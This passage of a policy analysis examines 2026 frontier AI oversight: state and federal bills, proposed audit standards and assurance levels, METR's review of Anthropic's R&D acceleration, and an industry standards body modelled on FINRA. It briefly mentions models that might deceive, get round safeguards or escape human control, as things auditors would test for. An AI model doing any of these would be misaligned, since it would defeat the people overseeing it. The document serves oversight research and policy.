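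The resulting report came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists its main recommendations. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing during training, development and use. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

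State baselines would change the basic arrangement in SB 53, because California would have to set limits itself, with data on catastrophic harm no better than the companies have. The baselines are still recommendations, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature starting in January.

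In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier at least every six months and show it unredacted documents. A verifier could lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry.

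After the consumer group Public Knowledge and others objected to an earlier draft, the sponsors had already narrowed the parts that would override state law, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan's revised version, released on 19 November, went further by setting a federal minimum and letting states keep stricter rules. It also added catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which makes it harder to pass in Congress.

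Two more proposals followed within a fortnight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put openly into law roughly what Conner says the administration already does.
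- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies. They would test models against government standards before even the company's own staff could use them.

SAFE comes closest to a common risk standard because the same government limits would apply to Alder and Birch. It would also cover internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Eighteen months is about half the time ISO usually needs to write a standard, but OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in less than three months.

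## Outside auditors and the standards proposed for them

Several 2026 pledges and bills call for outside evaluation of AI companies. Auditors, developers and researchers have made conflicting proposals about how much the evaluators should see, and so far no developer has to follow any of these proposals.

### What an auditor needs to see

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, tells customers that "our safeguards block most misuse". An outside auditor could begin by repeating Alder's tests. The auditor would need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), where the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practices its members use or have considered. A repeat test can expose a programming mistake or a score that changes when testers reword a prompt slightly.

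A test can be scored correctly and still measure the wrong thing. For example, an auditor who reads the test design may notice that the questions about pathogens cover general microbiology and reveal little about whether someone could make a weapon. This kind of review requires documents and expertise, but not access to the model. The auditor can also check Alder's whole argument, from the results to the release decision, for errors such as treating an absence of evidence as proof of safety. Alder must share its criteria for acceptable risk to make this check possible.

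Documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, so someone also has to test the safeguards by attacking them. The auditor needs a different version of the model depending on the question. An auditor judging the filters needs the model with the same filters that customers will get. Judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy requires a version with fewer safeguards, and Alder needs to trust the auditor's security before sharing it.

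The Forum also counts specialists who design tests for a developer as third-party assessors. A biosecurity expert might greatly improve Alder's tests, but someone who helps produce the evidence is in a poor position to audit it.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed much broader inspections. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

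Because audits differ in depth, the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. The table applies the levels to Alder's claim, using invented findings. Alder's own tests had shown that its filters stopped 95 percent of harmful requests.

| Level | What auditors can do | What they find at Alder | Misuse blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The filters stop fewer of the auditors' own prompts | 70% |
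| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess the company more broadly | Alder turns the filters off for some business customers, who make a fifth of the recorded misuse attempts | 56% |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems | An older product, missing from Alder's records, has no filters and attracts a fifth of all attempts | 45% |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception serious enough to matter | Alder did not give the auditors' accounts stronger filters than its customers get | 45%, with more confidence |

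At AAL-2, the filters stop 70 percent of four-fifths of the attempts, or 56 percent of the total. Accounting for the forgotten product reduces this to four-fifths of 56 percent, or about 45 percent. Alder's claim would therefore pass at AAL-2 and fail at AAL-3, although the filters had not changed. The 45 percent figure is still an estimate, because unnoticed misuse does not appear in any record.

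Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives some idea of how far current reviews are from those levels. METR saw the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, but cautioned that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

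Under the proposal, auditors would choose their own measures and could change the scope of the audit if they found something worrying. Alder could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, if Alder replaced its filters in March, it could not keep quoting a result from January.

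Alder also should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. An "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies.

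Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the practical obstacles, and the paper is frank about how little auditors can currently establish. But its case for the top two levels depends on research, most of which has not yet been done.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish their evidence, so that the field can learn enough to write standards.

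The objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for Alder's filters, which auditors can attack today. Alder would first have to tell them what it counts as misuse and over what period, and demanding that precision would be useful in itself.

### Keeping audit standards current

An audit standard specifies how auditors should conduct an inspection, while an AI standard specifies what developers' systems must do. Either can go out of date before it is finished. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (AI & Society, 2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that the field needs a permanent board to revise audit standards continually.

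In under a year, ChatGPT moved from the GPT-3.5 model to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit designed for the original chatbot would have missed risks from the later features. Larger models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted, and people can make a model more dangerous without changing it. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model together to pursue plans with many steps. Auditors who had examined the model as a text generator would not have tested for that.

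The questions in a fixed test can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Even if a developer never trains on the questions, it can use them to choose between versions of a model, which also inflates the score.

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company builds a model as well as the finished product, because an attacker can corrupt training data in ways that testers cannot detect in the final model. Auditors could also ask the company to predict a model's abilities before training and compare the prediction with the result. A mismatch would suggest that the developers understood their system less well than they thought.

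The board would also promote audits of safety culture, meaning how staff think and behave when safety conflicts with other goals. American aviation assessments cover employees' views of safety, and crewed spaceflight has given veto power to more junior decision-makers. At Alder, an auditor might ask engineers whether they had ever delayed a launch and what happened to them afterwards. Such interviews could reveal pressure that a model test would miss, though employees may hesitate to tell the truth if their managers can identify them.

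The paper acknowledges that companies could capture the board and weaken its standards. It says industry-led standards and audits are not credible, and it calls for continuing involvement from the public, governments and independent evaluators. But the people who know most about auditing frontier models often work for developers or depend on them for access. The board would lack expertise without these people, but it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest if it relied on them.

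Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Alder could not compare this year's audit with last year's if the board had changed the method in between, and smaller developers would struggle to keep up. Separate national boards could add to these problems, as inconsistent national rules have done for medicines, with particular harm to poorer countries. The paper's examples from aviation, nuclear power and medicine also have legal backing. Developers could ignore the standards of an AI board without such backing, however often the board updated them.

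### The Partnership's work on assurance

The Partnership on AI has focused on the auditors themselves. It uses "assurance" to cover all the work of measuring, evaluating and reporting whether an AI system deserves trust. It consulted people in the field during 2025 and published four reports in 2026 with Resaro, an AI assurance company. The Partnership's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists a working group of 21 people from companies, governments, law and civil society. Two were from Microsoft, and none were from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The group therefore had less direct experience of frontier models than the one that wrote the Partnership's deployment guidance.

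The first report describes who carries out assurance, when they do it and what they need. It identifies gaps in checks after release, cooperation between the groups involved and reasons to trust the assurers.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* has the most to offer a common standard. It recommends that governments prioritise a shared framework of skills and professional standards for assurers. It also recommends that professional associations publish their ethics rules and membership criteria, vet applicants and keep public registers. Supervisory bodies should regularly test members' competence and require them to keep their skills up to date and, once insurers offer suitable policies, to carry insurance against professional mistakes.

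Suppose an auditor approves Alder's filters without testing them. An employee of the audit firm could report this through a whistleblower channel, and the association would investigate. It could then publish the outcome and remove the auditor from its register. The Partnership suggests that membership agreements could let the association see information about clients so that it can carry out such investigations. Alder might resist that clause because it would let another organisation see its secrets.

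Removal from a register is a real penalty only if customers or regulators insist on registered auditors. Otherwise an auditor could leave the association and carry on working. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in 2026 was also going to certify auditors, which would have given the frontier companies a direct interest in the register.

According to the third report, organisations buy little outside assurance because of poor awareness of risk, inconsistent regulation and limited access to AI systems. The Partnership wants governments to require assurance when they buy or fund AI, and to encourage insurance, because insurers have their own reasons to demand evidence. Brundage and colleagues make similar recommendations. These measures could create steady work for auditors, but a company that needs a certificate to win a contract will also be tempted to hire whoever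 grants one most easily.

Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, the fourth report, addresses the practical problem of judging whether a system is good. Someone buying a car can look up its stopping distance and independent crash-test rating, but a buyer of AI software usually gets the seller's benchmark score. A medical transcription tool may score well on clear studio recordings, then fail in a noisy ward where people interrupt each other. Tests in realistic conditions would catch this, but their results are harder to compare, and they cost more, often more than smaller organisations can afford.

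People also mean different things by the same word. An engineer might call a hiring tool fair because its errors fall evenly across groups, while a disability campaigner might ask whether everyone can use it. Even after they agree on a measure, they must decide what result is acceptable, which depends on the use. The report tries to show that assessors can handle these choices through three case studies: a chatbot for official statistics, a legal research assistant and a maritime surveillance system. Resaro led the report and carried out the case studies itself, so they illustrate its method more than they test it.

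The report says that trustworthiness and performance are ultimately the same thing. This is convincing for a transcription tool, because an unreliable one performs badly. It is less convincing for frontier models, since a filter that blocks weapons advice may also block a biologist's legitimate questions.

### An early test

Few people have tested an assurance method and reported the results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype and applied it to two systems already in use. One labels documents at a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

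The assessor first uses a chart to identify who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, then interviews those people with a prepared set of questions. The assessor then uses a rubric to compare the answers, data and test results with best practice, and recommends improvements in a final report. Kim and colleagues call this assurance, and reserve "audit" for a check for noncompliance that usually comes after release. An assurer at the housing agency could ask how staff chose the tool's goals before anyone trained it, when changing them would still be easy.

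The team also interviewed six experts, and concluded from both exercises that the method was usable and could find problems specific to each system. This is only early evidence, since it comes from two systems and six interviews, and the researchers applied their own method. They did not establish that either system became safer as a result. Neither tool resembles a frontier model. An assessor of Alder's model would have to consider far more possible uses and deal with a company that has stronger reasons to keep its methods secret.

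### How much the developers would show

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, which could include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build frontier models, is more cautious. It says an assessor should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights.

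The Forum is reasonably cautious, because each extra person who sees a model's weights or a working method of defeating its filters could leak them. But letting Alder decide what information is necessary also lets it control what the auditor can discover. For example, an auditor who sees only test results would never learn about the forgotten product without filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise records that the auditors are not allowed to read.

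The Forum also leaves more decisions about the timing and depth of assessments to developers. It says that third-party assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some open-ended assessments, although this is still internal review.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the Forum's report was meant to describe members' practices and excluded wider auditing. The Forum also admits that few outside organisations can do this work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards, a point on which developers and would-be auditors agree.

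### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what an outsider can learn with unusually good access and how much of it the public may never see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess.

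METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI had contributed. If each model helps build the next one, dangerous abilities could emerge before a company's reviewers are prepared for them.

METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

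*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on "well specified tasks", which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it, and the team was not unanimous.

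Measured by a combined benchmark score, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The study is therefore good evidence that progress on such tasks had sped up, but weaker evidence of how much it sped up or how much AI was responsible.

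METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The public report, released in August, said that AI had not yet made Anthropic's research faster "by a factor of 2", but did not show how close the estimate was to that figure. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

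Readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

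That reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as profit, because publishing a method for faster AI research could speed up every laboratory. But Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public and had commercial reasons for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

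### What a common access rule would have to decide

METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms, and the differences show how much a common rule would have to settle. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their review, but it removed nothing. When a later team worked with Anthropic in November, the company could redact only non-public information, but it redacted heavily. That team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to hide, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of a company's openness.

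A rule would first need to set the minimum access auditors must have for each kind of conclusion. Test records and interviews may be enough to estimate how fast a company's models are improving, but auditors would need to use the model to confirm that Alder's filters work.

A shared standard would also have to say whether a company can remove a topic from a review after it has begun. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed the change. A rule could require every auditor to list abandoned checks and the company's reasons, which would at least discourage companies from stopping an inquiry when it became awkward.

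Redactions are harder, because only someone who has seen the hidden material can judge whether the company was right to hide it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and all auditors could have the same right. In an earlier review, in March, METR (2026) compared the full and published versions of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria. If auditors shared a version of those criteria, readers could compare redactions across companies. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending the full audit to the company's directors and, in some cases, to regulators, so that people with power over the executives can read the evidence.

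Cotra would set the default much closer to publication. Developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and outside scientists need the evidence to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. A rule could address both this view and Anthropic's concern by treating results and methods differently. A company might have to publish an estimate of how much its research had accelerated, including the uncertainty in that estimate, but be free to withhold the techniques behind the acceleration. Some evidence would still be hard to classify as one or the other, since a competitor could learn what to work on next from a precise account of a bottleneck.

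The rule would also need to protect auditors. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, but another evaluator might not take these steps. The waiting periods proposed by Brundage and colleagues would reduce the problem, but they would have drawbacks in a field with few qualified people.

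METR has shown that it will criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a weak staff survey. But METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A rule that let Anthropic choose a different evaluator next year without explaining why would leave that pressure in place.

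## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A developer could not swap a critical evaluator for a friendlier one if every developer had to use the same evaluation body. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. It would test the most capable models before release, and AI companies would pay for it under federal government oversight. The White House considered a similar plan, but it stalled. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no government oversight.

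### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He proposed a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding, because large-scale tests need a lot of computing power and the best testers are expensive to hire.

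Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has trained a new model. The model would count as "Frontier-class" if it passed certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks, wherever Alder was based and whether or not it planned to publish the weights. Alder would then hand the model over for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tried to get round its safeguards, and whether it showed signs of deception. They would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on matters of national security. A start-up with a weaker model would be exempt.

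The developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that no company could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests often, perhaps every three months at first.

The scheme would be voluntary at first, so Alder could refuse to take part. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would need to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Alder and its rival Birch would then have to meet the same pass mark, which no company framework or joint pledge has made rival developers do. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, several of which now say they would pause only if their competitors did.

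The wording on timing, "up to 30 days", sets only a maximum, so Alder could comply by submitting its model two days before launch. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stricter rule.

Hassabis wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds, from an interview, that independent members would hold a majority and that Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026.

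Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called the proposal thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, usually opposes regulation but preferred the proposal to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The sudden export controls on Anthropic's models in June had given companies a reason to want a written procedure.

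Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also published plans. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release under one American-led system. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they disagreed about the federal government's role. Amodei favoured a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

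### How FINRA works, and how well

FINRA is a private organisation, but American firms that sell shares to the public generally have to join it. It inspects its members, writes rules for them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and a firm can appeal to the SEC against a penalty.

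FINRA's members fund it, so its work does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. Members also cannot ignore its decisions, because a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business.

To limit the industry's influence, FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, warns that a majority may not be enough. It describes a "composition drift" in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. For example, a governor might join as a university professor and later take consulting work from a bank.

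Critics also say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who called its fines too low and said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring brokers over the investors it should protect.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", which would warn investors away, but it did not label any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting examined public records of complaints, regulatory action and links to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokers that seemed to qualify. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms that handle investors' disputes, and FINRA may have known something about the 13 that the public records left out, but it is still hard to see why no firm would deserve the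 label.

A version of FINRA for AI companies would probably find it harder to be strict. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without damaging its budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the AI body's costs, expelling any of them would remove a third of its income.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC has experience overseeing self-regulators but none in judging whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen.

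Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia seem to have contributed to the delay. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 李 blames their opposition. Gold (2026) also reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

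The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved, 李 writes. The three were already in talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates to before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

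*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House accord of 29 September left open the possibility of turning its voluntary steps into law. Trump said the companies involved would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

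Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. In early October he named four officials to lead a federal "Super Intelligence Force", including Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the force has no statutory authority. It therefore cannot supervise the companies' new body the way the SEC supervises FINRA.

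### What the authority would do

Most of what the public knows about the authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and the companies may have changed their plans since. In late September, its four main planned tasks were to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices.

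That last task could be particularly useful. All three companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, then chose different thresholds and baselines. If the authority defined one baseline for biological risk, a reviewer at Anthropic and a reviewer at Google could at least compare their results.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up with newer models. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job and that the centre was thought to have lost influence inside the administration, which supports their concern. If both organisations tested Alder's model and reached different verdicts, somebody would have to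 decide which verdict counted.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had also approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. According to 李, other names under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes and Christiano know the technical problems well, but each would need clear rules on conflicts of interest, because METR assesses the companies that would fund the authority and Christiano helps to govern one of them.

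Nobody has explained what the authority would do to a company that broke its rules. If Alder joined, skipped the tests and released its model, the authority could criticise Alder publicly or expel it, but Alder could keep selling the model because no law would require it to be a member. If an auditor had approved the model carelessly, the authority could withdraw the auditor's certificate, but the model would stay on sale.

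California's SB 53 could give the standards some indirect force. Alder would not have to promise in its published framework to meet the standards, but if it did, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise.

The table compares FINRA with the July proposal and the private plan.

| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | The authority, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up |
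| Whom they bind | Firms that sell securities to the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| What they require | Compliance with rules of conduct | Tests for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release | Outside tests before release, and incident reports |
| Who checks | FINRA's inspectors, under the SEC | The body's testers, with federal agencies where national security is involved | Certified auditors, and possibly the authority's own testers |
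| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Nothing specified at first; later, no US release | Undecided |

### Five design problems

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their analysis on 23 July, when a federal body still looked likely. Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the standards agency NIST. They thought a body like FINRA could work but identified five problems its designers would have to solve. Four of these would be at least as hard for a private authority to solve, and the fifth, independence, would be much harder.

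They compare a body funded by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies whose debt they rate and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose dividing the work into three parts. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, for instance by combining the security expertise of the research institute RAND with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

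This division is better than relying on the board alone, because Google could pay for the computers without influencing the pass mark. It would also be affordable, since writing a specification costs far less than testing large models. But a neutral funder is still needed, and none is named in the analysis.

National security creates a different conflict, because a finding that Alder's model can break into power stations would itself be dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearance within the intelligence services to tell testers about current threats, but not to write the tests. The body would publish general ratings, give detailed findings only to the developer, and classify the most dangerous details. They want these levels of disclosure set before the first alarming result,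 because officials tend to classify more and more without a limit.

The body would also need legitimacy with people who had no part in creating it. Governments in Brussels or Seoul may not trust a certificate from an organisation that American companies fund, and ordinary people may not trust an organisation that tests for weapons but ignores jobs and privacy. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funding for work on rights. Kahn points out that strict American tests could still become the world's standard, as other countries often follow the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. But a country could avoid the tests by building a model for its own military and never selling it in America.

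The fourth problem is access and talent. Companies currently decide release by release what an evaluator may see. Nguyen and colleagues would cover several years of funding and access to models, including those in internal use, in one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would recruit testers through scholarships that require a period of service, and write conflict-of-interest rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards one at Anthropic. A private authority could adopt all of this by contract if its founders agreed.

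Measurement is the hardest of the five because the necessary science is missing, and better rules cannot provide it. Benchmarks stop being useful as models improve, nobody reports the uncertainty in test results, and a certificate for today's model may be wrong after next month's update. The proposed remedy is to certify a company's process and continuous monitoring, describe early results as provisional, and revise the methods regularly.

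This advice conflicts with Hassabis's proposal that each frontier model should eventually have to pass a test before release, which is the part of his plan that would do most for a common standard. A certificate for a good process would let Alder and Birch keep different limits on risk. The body could first certify processes, while the tests are unreliable, and then introduce a pass mark for each danger once testers can measure it well enough. It could perhaps start with cyberattacks, since testers can watch a model try to break into a practice network.

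### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who runs the safety research group LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he said "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules was essential, and called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis's essay lacks that roadmap. It says formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work, but it sets no date or measure of success and does not say who would decide whether they work. The developers would fund the body and help write its first tests, so a company that disliked the results could argue for years that the tests were not yet reliable. A firmer version might make the tests compulsory after 12 months unless an outside panel found them unsound. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests, because delay would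 no longer keep the tests voluntary.

An even larger gap is that the private authority cannot require a company to pass a test before selling a model, because only a government can do that. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government must have the final say over standards and penalties, and notes that developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments. The leaders of one of the authority's founding companies now agree that a law is needed. On 30 November, Amodei proposed independent audits and government power to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

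A voluntary program can begin before Congress acts, and its early tests would give lawmakers something to build on. This is a good argument for a short trial, but it weakens the longer the trial lasts. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September appeal.

### The cartel charge

Some competitors fear that the authority would have too much power over them. In September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them".

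Suppose Birch, a company with annual revenue of $40 million, is about to release a model that competes with Google's. If the authority sets its frontier threshold just below the model's score, Birch may have to delay its launch and pay for an audit. A $5 million audit would cost an eighth of Birch's annual revenue, but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. Birch would also show an unreleased product to an organisation that its competitors fund.

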